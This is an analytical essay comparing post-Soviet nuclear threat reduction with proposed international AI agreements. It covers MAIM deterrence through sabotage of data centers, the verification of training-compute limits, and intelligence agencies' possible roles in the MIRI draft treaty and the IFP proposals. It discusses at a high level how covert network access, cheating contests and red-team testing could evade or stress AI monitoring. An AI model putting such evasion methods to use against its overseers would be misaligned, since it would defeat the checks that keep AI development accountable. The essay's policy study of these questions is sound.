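A report on nuclear security nearly wrecked the work in 1995. American and Russian leaders wanted a full account for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin, and the State and Defense Departments insisted that it include the laboratories' tentative plans for Russia's four warhead assembly plants, which held some of the country's largest stocks of bomb material. The Russian scientists had not yet persuaded their own government to accept the plans, and Moscow struck the plants out. The laboratories did not make up the lost progress until the winter of 1997–98, and the two governments never finished the report.

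Talmadge argues that this became normal after 1997. Success had brought the program more money, and officials in both capitals wanted tighter control. The scientists lost the freedom that had let them build trust and solve problems, and progress slowed. By 2005, after 13 years and more than $1 billion, the two countries had adequately secured less than half the loose nuclear material in the former Soviet Union.

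A simpler explanation is that the two sides did the easy work first. Talmadge rejects it because the laboratories started at some of the most sensitive sites in Russia, and because similar work on the Russian navy's nuclear fuel continued to go well while the rest stalled. Her answer is strong but incomplete, because the four assembly plants, which came last, were harder than anything the scientists had tried before. Many of her sources worked at the laboratories and had reason to prefer laboratory leadership, although she warned that interviews can introduce bias.

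Need, as well as friendship between scientists, also made the early work possible. In *The Experience of Russia and the United States in Cooperation on Protection*, Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin, who worked at the Kurchatov Institute, give need more of the credit, saying the work succeeded because both countries urgently wanted it from the start.

Talmadge thought officials should set goals, find money and provide a legal framework, while scientists negotiated each project and supervised the work. Weiner's account of the same laboratories supports giving officials that role. Without firm direction, the laboratories spent money meant for Russian scientists largely on themselves.

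### Who gained in Russia, and who had to let foreigners in

The atomic energy ministry probably gained the most. The United States supplied the largest share of the foreign money and expertise for Russian nuclear security, according to the Stimson Center, and much of it went to sites that the ministry controlled. Mikhailov, the minister, also gained authority, because the Russian state was weak in 1992 and 1993 and he could approve cooperation largely on his own.

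The institutes received equipment, foreign contacts and pay for their staff. The results were more mixed for their directors, because the ISTC paid scientists directly, which took away some of the directors' control over money. Contracts between laboratories suited directors better because they negotiated and signed these themselves.

There is much less evidence about the military. vaee's newsletter *Russian Nuclear Security Update #18* identifies the Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate as responsible for warheads not mounted on missiles or aircraft. The ministry cooperated with the US Energy Department on protecting nuclear materials, and the National Academies' *Introduction* to a study of the partnership cites a Russian paper on that experience. The navy's willingness to continue when other work stalled suggests that it valued the help. It is unclear whether the directorate did. In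 2024 the directorate was working with equipment manufacturers to train its staff on surveillance drones and defenses against hostile ones, so it evidently kept improving its security after American help ended.

The FSB had the most to lose from foreign access. In *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership*, Bukharin (2003) acknowledges that research on such a secretive service is partly speculative, but he quotes its officers at length. The deputy head of the FSB's office in Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) said that American laboratories were hiring "retired military" people who were really intelligence officers. He also said that the FSB had refused entry to about ten delegations in 2001, most of them from American laboratories.

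The FSB also had institutional reasons to look for spies. Between 1991 and 1999 it had eight directors and lost many of its best officers, and its budget shrank. Catching a spy was a rare chance for promotion, and a well-publicized case could show politicians that the service still mattered. NATO's expansion and its 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia made a harder line more popular.

The FSB had some reason to suspect spying. Managers of Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention came to argue that the program was useful because it helped the United States understand Russia's nuclear complex. American programs also failed to coordinate their visits, so several teams would ask to see the same secret site and experts, and then create few jobs. According to the Arms Control Association article, some Russians concluded that the Americans had come for "nuclear tourism" and spying. This doesn't show that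 the visitors were intelligence officers, but an FSB officer would have had trouble telling a program manager from a spy.

### Could the FSB have had a stake?

The FSB also had a professional interest in better security at nuclear sites, because it was responsible for preventing nuclear terrorism. One of its special units tested the defenses at Sarov by setting up a fake business that took children to religious sites. The unit used a nearby convent as a base and found that terrorists with diving equipment could enter the city by river.

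Bukharin proposed building on that interest through a formal agreement between the US Energy Department and the FSB, starting with unclassified exchanges on how to test security and assess threats. The agreement would have given the FSB information and the equal standing that Russian services wanted from their Western counterparts. Before September 2001, the FSB had asked for cooperation against terrorism and received little response.

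The FSB's main job was still to work against American intelligence inside Russia, and neither side trusted the other with details. When Washington complained that Russian institutes were helping Iran, the FSB called the information too vague to use. American agencies would not give more because they feared the FSB would warn the institutes. There was some contact. In 1994, for example, Energy Department officials visited the service's headquarters to promise that the nuclear security program was not espionage. But that promise gave the FSB nothing it would have missed if the program ended.

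### Russia leaves

On 11 August 2010 Russia's president signed a decree to withdraw from the agreement that had created the ISTC. The government gave no official reason. According to Fedchenko, some experts traced the decision to objections that Russians had raised when the center began. They had worried that foreigners would influence Russian science and security, and that directors would lose control of money inside their own institutes. By 2010 Russia could afford to act on these objections.

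The Nunn-Lugar umbrella agreement, which had legally protected American work in Russia, lapsed in 2013, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower arrangement. PIR Center (2013), a Russian research institute, described the new arrangement as a new and equal format of partnership, and thought both governments had been right not to end their cooperation for good.

The new format had little time to work. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended its nuclear contacts with Moscow under the G-8 and a joint presidential commission, according to a 2015 account by Khlopkov, who runs a Moscow research center and advises Russia's Security Council. Most of the remaining work at Russian nuclear sites ended around the turn of 2015, and Americans could no longer visit to check on security. HSToday, summarizing a later report by congressional auditors, writes that Russian sites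 had by then generally become better at maintaining their security systems, though concerns remained.

Russia's budget had recovered, which helps explain the first two departures. In 2007 Turpen already described Russia as flaunting its oil wealth. She also found officials and members of Congress in Washington looking for an "exit strategy", so interest was fading on the American side too. But money does not explain why Moscow signed a new agreement in 2013 instead of letting the old one lapse.

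Resentment of being a recipient fits that decision better. *Building a Genuine U.S.-Russian Partnership for Nuclear Security* criticizes the American practice of sending teams with no Russian members to evaluate each nuclear security project. For the Kurchatov demonstration, by contrast, the two sides had planned everything together and half the equipment was Russian. Both presidents had endorsed a more equal partnership in 2005, and the 2013 agreement was supposed to provide one. The cooperation still ended, so resentment was probably not the whole problem either.

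The FSB's opposition grew from the late 1990s, yet joint work continued for more than a decade. This suggests that the service could restrict cooperation but not stop it while the ministry and the institutes still needed the help. The break over Ukraine explains why most of the remaining work ended when it did, but not the decision on the ISTC, which came four years earlier.

These causes probably worked together. As Russia grew richer, the organizations that had gained most from cooperation needed it less, while the FSB's reasons for opposing it remained. By 2014 no powerful organization in Moscow seems to have had enough at stake to defend cooperation in a political crisis.

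### Threat reduction outside Russia

By then the American programs had been moving elsewhere for years. Congress let Nunn-Lugar money be spent outside the former Soviet Union, and Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention added "Global" to its name and began work in Iraq and Libya. The Defense Department and the US Centers for Disease Control employed former biological weapons scientists in Central Asia and the South Caucasus to watch for disease outbreaks. Turpen considered this one of the best-designed programs because it gave the scientists useful work that their own countries needed.

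The International Science and Technology Center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan after Russia left. Its work since then may still reduce the danger from weapons knowledge, but it gives no Russian agency a reason to keep an agreement with Washington.

Christopher Ford, the reviewer of Weiner's book, spoke in June 2022 at a conference on the future of these programs, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the edited text of his remarks, *Reimagining Cooperative Threat Reduction for Strategic Competition*, he called the moment "an important inflection point" and said some rethinking was probably in order.

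## Which AI sabotage capabilities could be used for monitoring

The Nunn-Lugar programs tried to draw people out of weapons work. A recent proposal for AI assumes that governments will keep their saboteurs, and treats the threat they pose as a possible route to verification. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country might dominate the others if it alone had superintelligence, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to disable any project that threatened either outcome, and think this prospect would discourage governments from starting one.

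Under MAIM, governments would threaten to stop a project before it succeeded, whereas a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterward. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that deterrence can start with what each country can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification."

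### Why agencies would spy anyway

Some critics doubt that governments will see the danger early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence officers "do not need much excuse to spy on rival AI development" and that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centers. Such work against a rival's technology is their job even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that many American security analysts already understand the strategic case, and they assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert.

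This account of threat-focused organizations is plausible, but it explains only the first step. An agency that would spy and prepare attacks anyway does not need an agreement to justify its mission or budget. The CIA was in a similar position in 1969, because the United States would have flown the agency's satellites even without SALT.

The threat of sabotage encourages verification because governments fear mistaken attacks. A government whose data centers might be attacked has a reason to show its rivals that the centers run only ordinary services. A government considering an attack would also benefit, because inspections would give it better evidence than espionage alone. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would hurry to adopt verification without such pressure. They also think that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. Hendrycks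 and colleagues therefore combine espionage, verification, sabotage, and "joint off-switches" that several governments would control together.

In the later essay, verification would "supplement" spying and sabotage, not replace them. The original paper advises governments to expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects. It also recommends formal understandings not to fortify data centers, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers exposed to each other's missiles. Under MAIM, security agencies would therefore continue to threaten AI projects with sabotage while taking on verification, and the sabotage mission might grow.

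### What each capability contributes

The paper's example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves up through covert and open sabotage to physical attacks. Saboteurs have to know where a project is, what it depends on and who works on it. Monitors need much of the same information, so sabotage and monitoring overlap most at the espionage stage.

| Capability | Use in sabotage | Use in monitoring | What the agency would have to give up |
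|---|---|---|---|
| Locating data centers | Identifies targets | Shows whether a government has declared all its sites | Little, apart from some secrecy about its sensors |
| Tracing chips and suppliers | Shows where to block or tamper with deliveries | Compares chips sold with chips declared | Tampering with deliveries |
| Human sources | Provide insiders who can do damage | Reveal undeclared sites or work | Recruiting insiders to do damage |
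| Access to networks | Opens the way to corrupt or delete a project's work | Shows what the computers are doing | The ability to change anything, which a rival cannot easily check |
| Means of disruption | Do the damage | None | The capability itself, or any use outside agreed enforcement |

An agency would give up the least by locating data centers. Large ones have conspicuous cooling equipment and electrical substations, give off a lot of heat, and in many cases appear in public reports, so an attacker would learn little new from confirmation that one exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a catalog by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to identify sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites and had only public sources, so an intelligence service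 should be able to find more.

Ownership is easier to establish than location. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the same chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. This was possible partly because very few firms make advanced chips, which leaves a short trail from factory to buyer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) rates supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification even when a site has only 16 chips. The paper includes a full draft agreement and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely.

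Sales records miss smuggled chips, however, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An agency that already follows smuggling networks could fill some of this gap. But it would have to stop tampering with shipments, because a government that feared sabotage would not want a rival to know where its chips were or when they would arrive.

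Human sources create a similar conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders who could damage a project from within, some of them under extortion. Scher and colleagues want insiders to report secret projects, and they rate whistleblowers as very useful at sites of every size. The same insider could do either. If an agency is known for recruiting saboteurs, the host country's security service will suspect any scientist who talks to a foreign inspector of being one. The FSB reacted in much the same way to American laboratory visits, though it had less reason to.

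### Why access to a network is different

A reconnaissance satellite records light, heat or radio signals from outside and cannot alter what it observes. A government that promises not to jam it gives up some secrecy, but its missiles and computers keep working as before. This made the non-interference clauses of 1972 tolerable to both superpowers, even though each also used its satellites to find targets.

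Someone who has entered a computer network to watch a system may also be able to damage it. Reading developers' messages is on the lowest rung of the MAIM ladder, while stealing a model and secretly degrading its training are on the next. Actions on both rungs can begin with the same access. A defender who discovers an intruder cannot be sure whether the intruder means to watch or do damage, and the intruder can switch later without breaking in again. The defender's safest response is to remove the intruder and fix the weakness that let them in.

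To keep a promise not to interfere with this kind of monitoring, the host would therefore have to leave a known weakness in place, and criminals or other governments might find it too. The agency also could not easily show the host what it was collecting, because its access depends on the host not knowing how it got in. Monitoring by satellite is easier, because a country can know that a satellite is overhead and still be unable to hide a missile silo from it.

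The MIRI draft leaves this problem unresolved. Its definition of national technical means lists "cyber" capabilities alongside satellites and signals collection, and it repeats the SALT promises not to interfere with those means or use deliberate concealment. Another article allows governments, as a last resort, to use cyber operations to sabotage a project that breaks the rules. Taken literally, these provisions might require a government to tolerate a foreign agency's access to its networks, even though the agency could later use that access to disable the government's computers.

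A government could object that such an intrusion was never lawful monitoring, because the draft also repeats the old condition that technical means must respect international law. Harris found the same loophole in the SALT clauses, which would have let Moscow declare satellite observation to be espionage. The objection would be stronger against network access, because an intruder can do damage. Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration and leave many details to negotiators, who could delete the word "cyber."

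Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight other proposals and found that six would use satellites to find hidden sites, while only two would use cyber or signals intelligence. The second count may be slightly low because the comparison leaves out the MIRI draft.

Governments could instead get the same information from equipment that the host agrees to install. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was following the rules. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. The host could inspect the system before switching it on, which it cannot do with a secret intrusion. If the system worked, the agency's hackers would also have less to contribute.

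### How quickly a visible site could break the limit

The MIRI draft would ban any new training run that used more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could reach the lower figure in 7.3 days. They assume efficient, low-precision arithmetic and chips that do useful work half the time, which comes to about 989 trillion operations per second for each chip:

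16 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Now suppose the site has 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times as many. The banned amount is 100 times the lower figure, so the site would cross the limit in 7.3 × 100 ÷ 625 days, or about 28 hours.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | The draft's rating of satellites and aircraft for international verification |
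|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Very useful |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | About 117 days | No use listed |
| 16 | About 2 years | No use listed |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten give a similar limit, writing that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts but might miss those that use less. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment.

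The data centers that outsiders can find most easily are also the ones that could be used to break the limit fastest. Satellite images may give months of warning that someone is building a large data center, but almost none that its owner has begun a banned training run, because the building looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Under SALT, the parties used satellites to count the launchers that the agreement limited, whereas a data center is only the place where a violation might happen. Outside observation can therefore help inspectors decide where to go, but it cannot replace records or equipment inside.

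Speed matters less if a small violation does little harm, as Helms argued about banned mobile missiles. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately cautious. Developers had already trained well-known models with several times as much compute, and Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained just above the limit to be dangerous. A run 100 times larger would take the same site about 117 days. Monitors would have time to respond if they knew the run was under way, but a site with 100,000 chips could finish it in 12 days.

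Satellites might miss a site with only 1,000 chips, which would need 12 days to reach the limit. Ten such sites would have the computing power of one large site if their owner could coordinate training among them.

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is also shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10,000 chips 28 hours to train would take about 3,300 chips the same time in one year, and about 1,100 in two. By then a government could train it at a site that satellites might not find. The MIRI draft would restrict AI research partly to prevent this.

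Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will become unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or controlling declared sites. Chip tracking could also make the search much smaller, because monitors who knew where every new chip went would need to look for hidden chips only when the agreement began. An agency hoping for lasting work under an AI agreement would do better to invest in tracking chips than in searching satellite images.

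### Poor visibility and mistaken attacks

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress in AI may be hard to see even at a known site. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to progress when a better algorithm can replace some of them. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took far less infrastructure than its American rivals and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. He adds that progress may come in sudden bursts, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, some at several sites.

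Arnold worries that governments could either overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a powerful new design, and governments could make their progress look slower by spreading false information. He is also skeptical of relying on AI inspectors, because developers might pass a critical threshold before anyone has built such inspectors.

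Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least includes measures to reduce it. They give the same answer to Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, a research organization, who warned that poor intelligence might lead a government to attack too early. The reply is fair about where the danger comes from, but verification is supposed to mature gradually. Until it does, governments would be relying on the evidence that Arnold and Rehman distrust when deciding whether to attack.

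They also disagree about how much time a government would have. MAIM's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft, argued that this could happen within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that better transparency would let governments set earlier red lines if necessary. Much of the case for monitoring depends on this forecast, because inspectors who need several weeks to establish what a laboratory is doing would be useful only if the recursion takes months or longer.

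Arnold sees only a fine line between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to beat it. An agency inside a rival's laboratory could tell its government whether the rival is complying and also pass the rival's methods to developers at home. Those developers would value the access even without an agreement.

### Whether sabotage would deter

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would be an effective deterrent. AI improves in small steps, so a rival may not know which one should provoke a response, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim of an attack could rebuild its data centers or move the work elsewhere. The attacker would also risk retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest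 that China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that much the same American threat shows deterrence can work without a precise red line, because no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But their critics could reply that if the threat of nuclear retaliation protects the power grid, it might also protect American data centers from the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

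Rehman and colleagues made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival destroy it, so a determined government might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Abecassis similarly argued that an attack would not do enough damage to stop a committed rival.

The reply to Rehman's objection is that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't stop a project. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on defenses, which slows its research. Rivals can also push it toward safer methods by threatening only the riskiest ones, such as an intelligence recursion. This selective threat is a better answer than the slowdown alone, because a country could avoid attack by giving up one method and keeping the rest of its AI work.

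However, a narrow threat requires much more precise monitoring. Outside observers can see that a data center is busy, but not whether AI systems inside it are designing their successors without human help. To find out, a government would need inspectors, instruments that the host accepted, or secret access to the network. A more convincing threat of sabotage might make secret access harder to get, because the host would have more reason to build defenses against sabotage, and these would tend to block secret monitoring too.

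Abecassis's part in the MIRI draft is consistent with his doubts about MAIM, even though the draft keeps sabotage as a last resort. Under the draft, governments would first agree on limits and ways to check them, so an attack would enforce a known rule. Under MAIM's simplest form, which needs no treaty, each government would decide for itself what justified an attack.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

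Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, warns in his August article *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can reduce the room for an agreement. He considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, but a country that expected its lead to last would have little reason to give advance notice.

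Like Vaynman, Daley worries about what a rival can learn by using software to combine harmless details. Reports on chip use over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's computing capacity is. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might find in data that its rival stored today.

If the government feared that monitoring would be used for spying, it would provide less data, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could cite this doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which would revive the fear of spying. Daley argues that AI makes each part of this cycle worse.

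In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better software reduces the access needed to catch a cheat, but it also reduces the access the host can safely allow. An agreement becomes harder only if the safe level of access falls faster than the level needed. Daley shows how that could happen but measures neither level, so his argument does not establish that it is likely.

He calls his main remedy filterability. A monitoring system would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the host could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have tested ways of limiting such leaks on six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile government. A filter also can't control what an intelligence agency learns by combining the approved data with its own secret sources.

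Daley also says that monitoring fails as a warning if it finds a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model. At the 10,000-chip site, monitors would have a little over a day to find such a run.

### What a sabotage unit would gain or lose

A large intelligence service that employs both image analysts and hackers could gain from an AI agreement by moving some of its staff to monitoring work. A unit that specializes in breaking into and disrupting networks would have more trouble, because its main skills are the ones a rival would find hardest to accept in a monitor, and other offices are better prepared to search satellite images or trace chips.

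The unit would also have a reason to keep quiet about violations, which is a serious fault in a monitor. Any agency that reveals a violation may lose its source, but this unit could also lose the chance to make a planned attack through the same opening in the rival's network. Passing the evidence privately to an international inspectorate would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The unit has little financial reason to prefer an agreement. MAIM's supporters already want governments to expand their ability to attack AI projects, and the unit can justify its budget by pointing to a rival, as the NRO did when it declined to tie its satellites to SALT. The unit would gain from legal protection for its network access, but that is the protection a rival is least likely to grant.

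Testing proposed monitoring systems would suit the unit's skills better. Daley wants experts to do this before governments adopt the systems, to learn what they miss, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. People who plan intrusions should be good at this, as the FSB's special unit was at finding ways into Sarov. They could do it without entering a rival's networks, and the work would exist only as long as governments wanted a monitoring system. But they might keep the best methods of evasion for their own government's use, so the independent checks and jointly trusted panel that Daley calls for would be important.

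Testing would probably employ far fewer people than preparing attacks does. If governments still relied on sabotage to enforce an agreement, the sabotage unit would lose little from the change, but it would also lose little if the agreement collapsed. If governments gave up sabotage, the unit would lose most of its mission and much of the new monitoring work would go to other offices, so it would have good reason to oppose the agreement from the start.

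## Roles proposed for intelligence agencies and researchers in an AI agreement

Governments could give monitoring work to intelligence agencies as a whole without first converting the units that specialize in sabotage. Two proposals describe such work in detail. One is a set of 23 recommendations that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published in 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. The other is the MIRI draft agreement of November 2025.

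### Work that needs no treaty

IFP wants the government to be able to restrict the riskiest automated AI research if that becomes necessary, but does not ask it to slow research now. It chose measures that would be worth having even if the danger never appeared. This makes the recommendations easier to adopt, but it also means that most of the work would go on without an agreement and so would give an agency little reason to want one.

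The recommendation closest to the CIA's work under SALT is that intelligence agencies should learn to monitor foreign AI computing by themselves. They would use intercepted signals, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip sales to find out where rivals keep large numbers of chips and what the chips are used for. IFP compares this to the way American intelligence tracks nuclear material in support of the IAEA. Instruments inside declared data centers prove little if the other country also has undeclared data centers. Governments might also want a deal before such instruments are ready, which is plausible because, by IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. Intelligence agencies would then have to vouch for compliance.

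Learning what the chips are used for is the harder part, because it requires informants or network access that a rival could mistake for sabotage preparations.

IFP also wants intelligence officers to test verification methods for weaknesses. It proposes that government and industry build a pilot data center where every important use of the chips can be checked. Intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers would then look for ways to cheat. A separate contest would give teams small computer clusters and mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. IFP wants the government's best operators involved because it doubts that any contest would match what they could do.

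China would have to trust equipment whose flaws American intelligence had studied first, which would be difficult. IFP concedes that even ordinary US government involvement might reduce foreign confidence in the technology, but considers speed more important. If a treaty ever relied on the equipment, Chinese experts would presumably insist on trying to break its security too.

IFP proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, build working prototypes that would let a company prove how it was using its chips without exposing its secrets. The precedent is Project Vela, in which DARPA, then called ARPA, worked on ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. The Joint Chiefs had asked for such work in the fourth of their safeguards. But DARPA has many other projects, so it would lose little if the chip project ended.

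IFP also recommends that the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI form a joint organization focused on Chinese technology. Its targets would include AI executives, regulators and laboratory computer systems. It would warn of dangerous Chinese advances, evasion of American export controls, and broken promises about managing risk. Only the last of these tasks is verification, so monitoring could easily become a small part of a larger contest. If an agreement collapsed, the other two tasks would continue and probably grow.

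| IFP proposal | Mission | Money | Information | Would the agency lose it without an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor foreign AI computing | Yes | No sum named | Yes, from its own collection | No |
| Test verification methods | Yes | No sum named | Knowledge of how to evade them | Partly, because demand for the methods would fall |
| DARPA prototypes | Yes | No sum named | Little | Partly |
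| Joint organization on Chinese technology | Yes, mostly competitive | No sum named | Yes, including wider access to raw intelligence | No |

The missing sums matter because IFP specifies funding for other work, such as at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

The proposals could still be useful to a future treaty. SALT was possible because reconnaissance satellites were already in orbit. Building monitoring systems first makes an agreement easier to sign, but the agency that owns them can keep them whatever happens to the agreement.

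IFP also proposes lengthening the American lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months and thinks could exceed two years in the best case. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States time and bargaining power. But Daley's argument about advance notice suggests that a country confident of its lead has less to gain from letting a rival monitor it.

### What the draft treaty would give the agencies

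Under Article X of the MIRI draft agreement, each government would monitor the others with its own resources, including its intelligence services. A joint Coalition Technical Body would set standards, receive declarations and collect what governments report. An Executive Council would oversee it. The Council's first two members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

Article X also contains the non-interference promises copied from SALT. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the joint body its own intelligence service because none as capable as governments would need has ever existed, and because they expect governments to spy on AI projects anyway. The draft includes no general duty to share intelligence, though a government that discovers a banned training run must report it. An agency could therefore withhold much other intelligence to protect a source. Under the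 draft, the joint body must guard secrets well enough to persuade agencies to risk sharing intelligence.

Much more information would flow the other way. The joint body would have to give the American and Chinese verification teams everything it received or produced, unfiltered. This would include a register of every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, listing each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days.

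This gives agencies a real stake in the agreement, because they could not collect most of that information alone and would stop receiving it if the agreement ended. The arrangement is also the opposite of the one-way rule that a UN panel recommended after American agencies had used the inspections in Iraq for their own purposes. The draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site, and after a special inspection they may report only what concerns the agreement. But a sabotage unit could choose targets from the same register that verification teams would use to decide where to look.

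National intelligence would also matter because governments could block the draft's inspections. A government could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and inspectors would get in within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council must approve unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The inspected government must also accept the individual inspectors. Secret intelligence might be the only evidence about the sites that worried a rival most, and outsiders would be no better able to check it than they were to check the CIA's measurement of the SS-19.

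Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services and armed forces may want no monitoring at all in their data centers, some of which will exceed the 16-chip limit without doing any AI work. Article VII of the draft therefore allows lighter and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Like the promises that won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963, this reduces what the agencies lose. But it could also make these sites the best place to hide a violation, and the draft's commentary acknowledges that other countries might think the arrangement unfair.

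### Sabotage as a last resort

Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions." A government with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to do so, may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy its data center. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to change a regime or take territory.

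The draft seriously limits the purposes for which a government may attack, but only weakly limits who decides to attack. A single government may act on its own judgment, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterward. The draft requires consensus for the Council's "proactive" decisions. If a ruling that an attack was unjustified counts as proactive, the United States or China could veto any ruling against itself.

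Other articles would make an attack easier. Article V moves scattered chips into declared sites, partly because consolidated assets "are easier to surveil and disable if necessary," according to the commentary. Sabotage units would also have to keep their plans and tools current, because a last resort has to work to be a deterrent. Scher and colleagues openly describe deterrence as core to the agreement. Sabotage would legally be held in reserve, but agencies would remain as able to carry it out as before, so monitoring would supplement that ability.

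The draft even offers saboteurs a stake. Governments would promise not to treat a properly limited Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. Today a unit that disabled a foreign data center could expect no such protection. The promise would give the unit a reason to value the agreement, but a perverse one, because the protection is useful only if the unit attacks something. A nuclear power whose most valuable laboratory had just been destroyed might also ignore the promise.

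The commentary's precedents are the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. These show that governments do use force against forbidden programs. They are less encouraging as precedents for monitoring, because inspections were set back in both countries.

Article VII could reduce the need for secret sabotage by allowing chips to carry remote controls that let the Executive Council switch them off if it can't verify compliance. Because the United States and China would each have a veto, neither could use these controls against the other. The commentary on withdrawal suggests "mutual killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but the draft articles don't include them. If both governments trusted such switches, they would need fewer people trying to break into each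 other's data centers. The switches would also add a weakness that hackers could try to exploit.

### Keeping researchers out of banned work

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips, because better methods would otherwise weaken its limits on computing power. Article IX requires each country to have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organizations and track where people with relevant experience work.

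The draft cites the ISTC as precedent for this last measure. The comparison is weak, because the ISTC did not track its scientists on days it wasn't paying them. The ISTC is a better precedent for paying people, but no article of the draft provides for paying researchers to change jobs, and the commentary mentions incentives only briefly. An appendix suggests compensating people who hand over their chips, so under the plan as written, the owner of the computers might get money while the person who used them gets only threats.

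In the commentary, Scher and colleagues also cite Project Overcast, the secret American program that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a case of controlling experts by paying them well. But the program kept those engineers from working for the Soviet Union by putting them to work for a rival government, which is what an AI agreement would have to prevent.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects, while automated checks of code and of what AI models are asked to do would suit known companies. Some of the other measures would use intelligence officers' skills directly, such as a sting operation in which officers could pose as a secret project to see who agreed to join. None of the 28 is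 a program of civilian jobs or grants.

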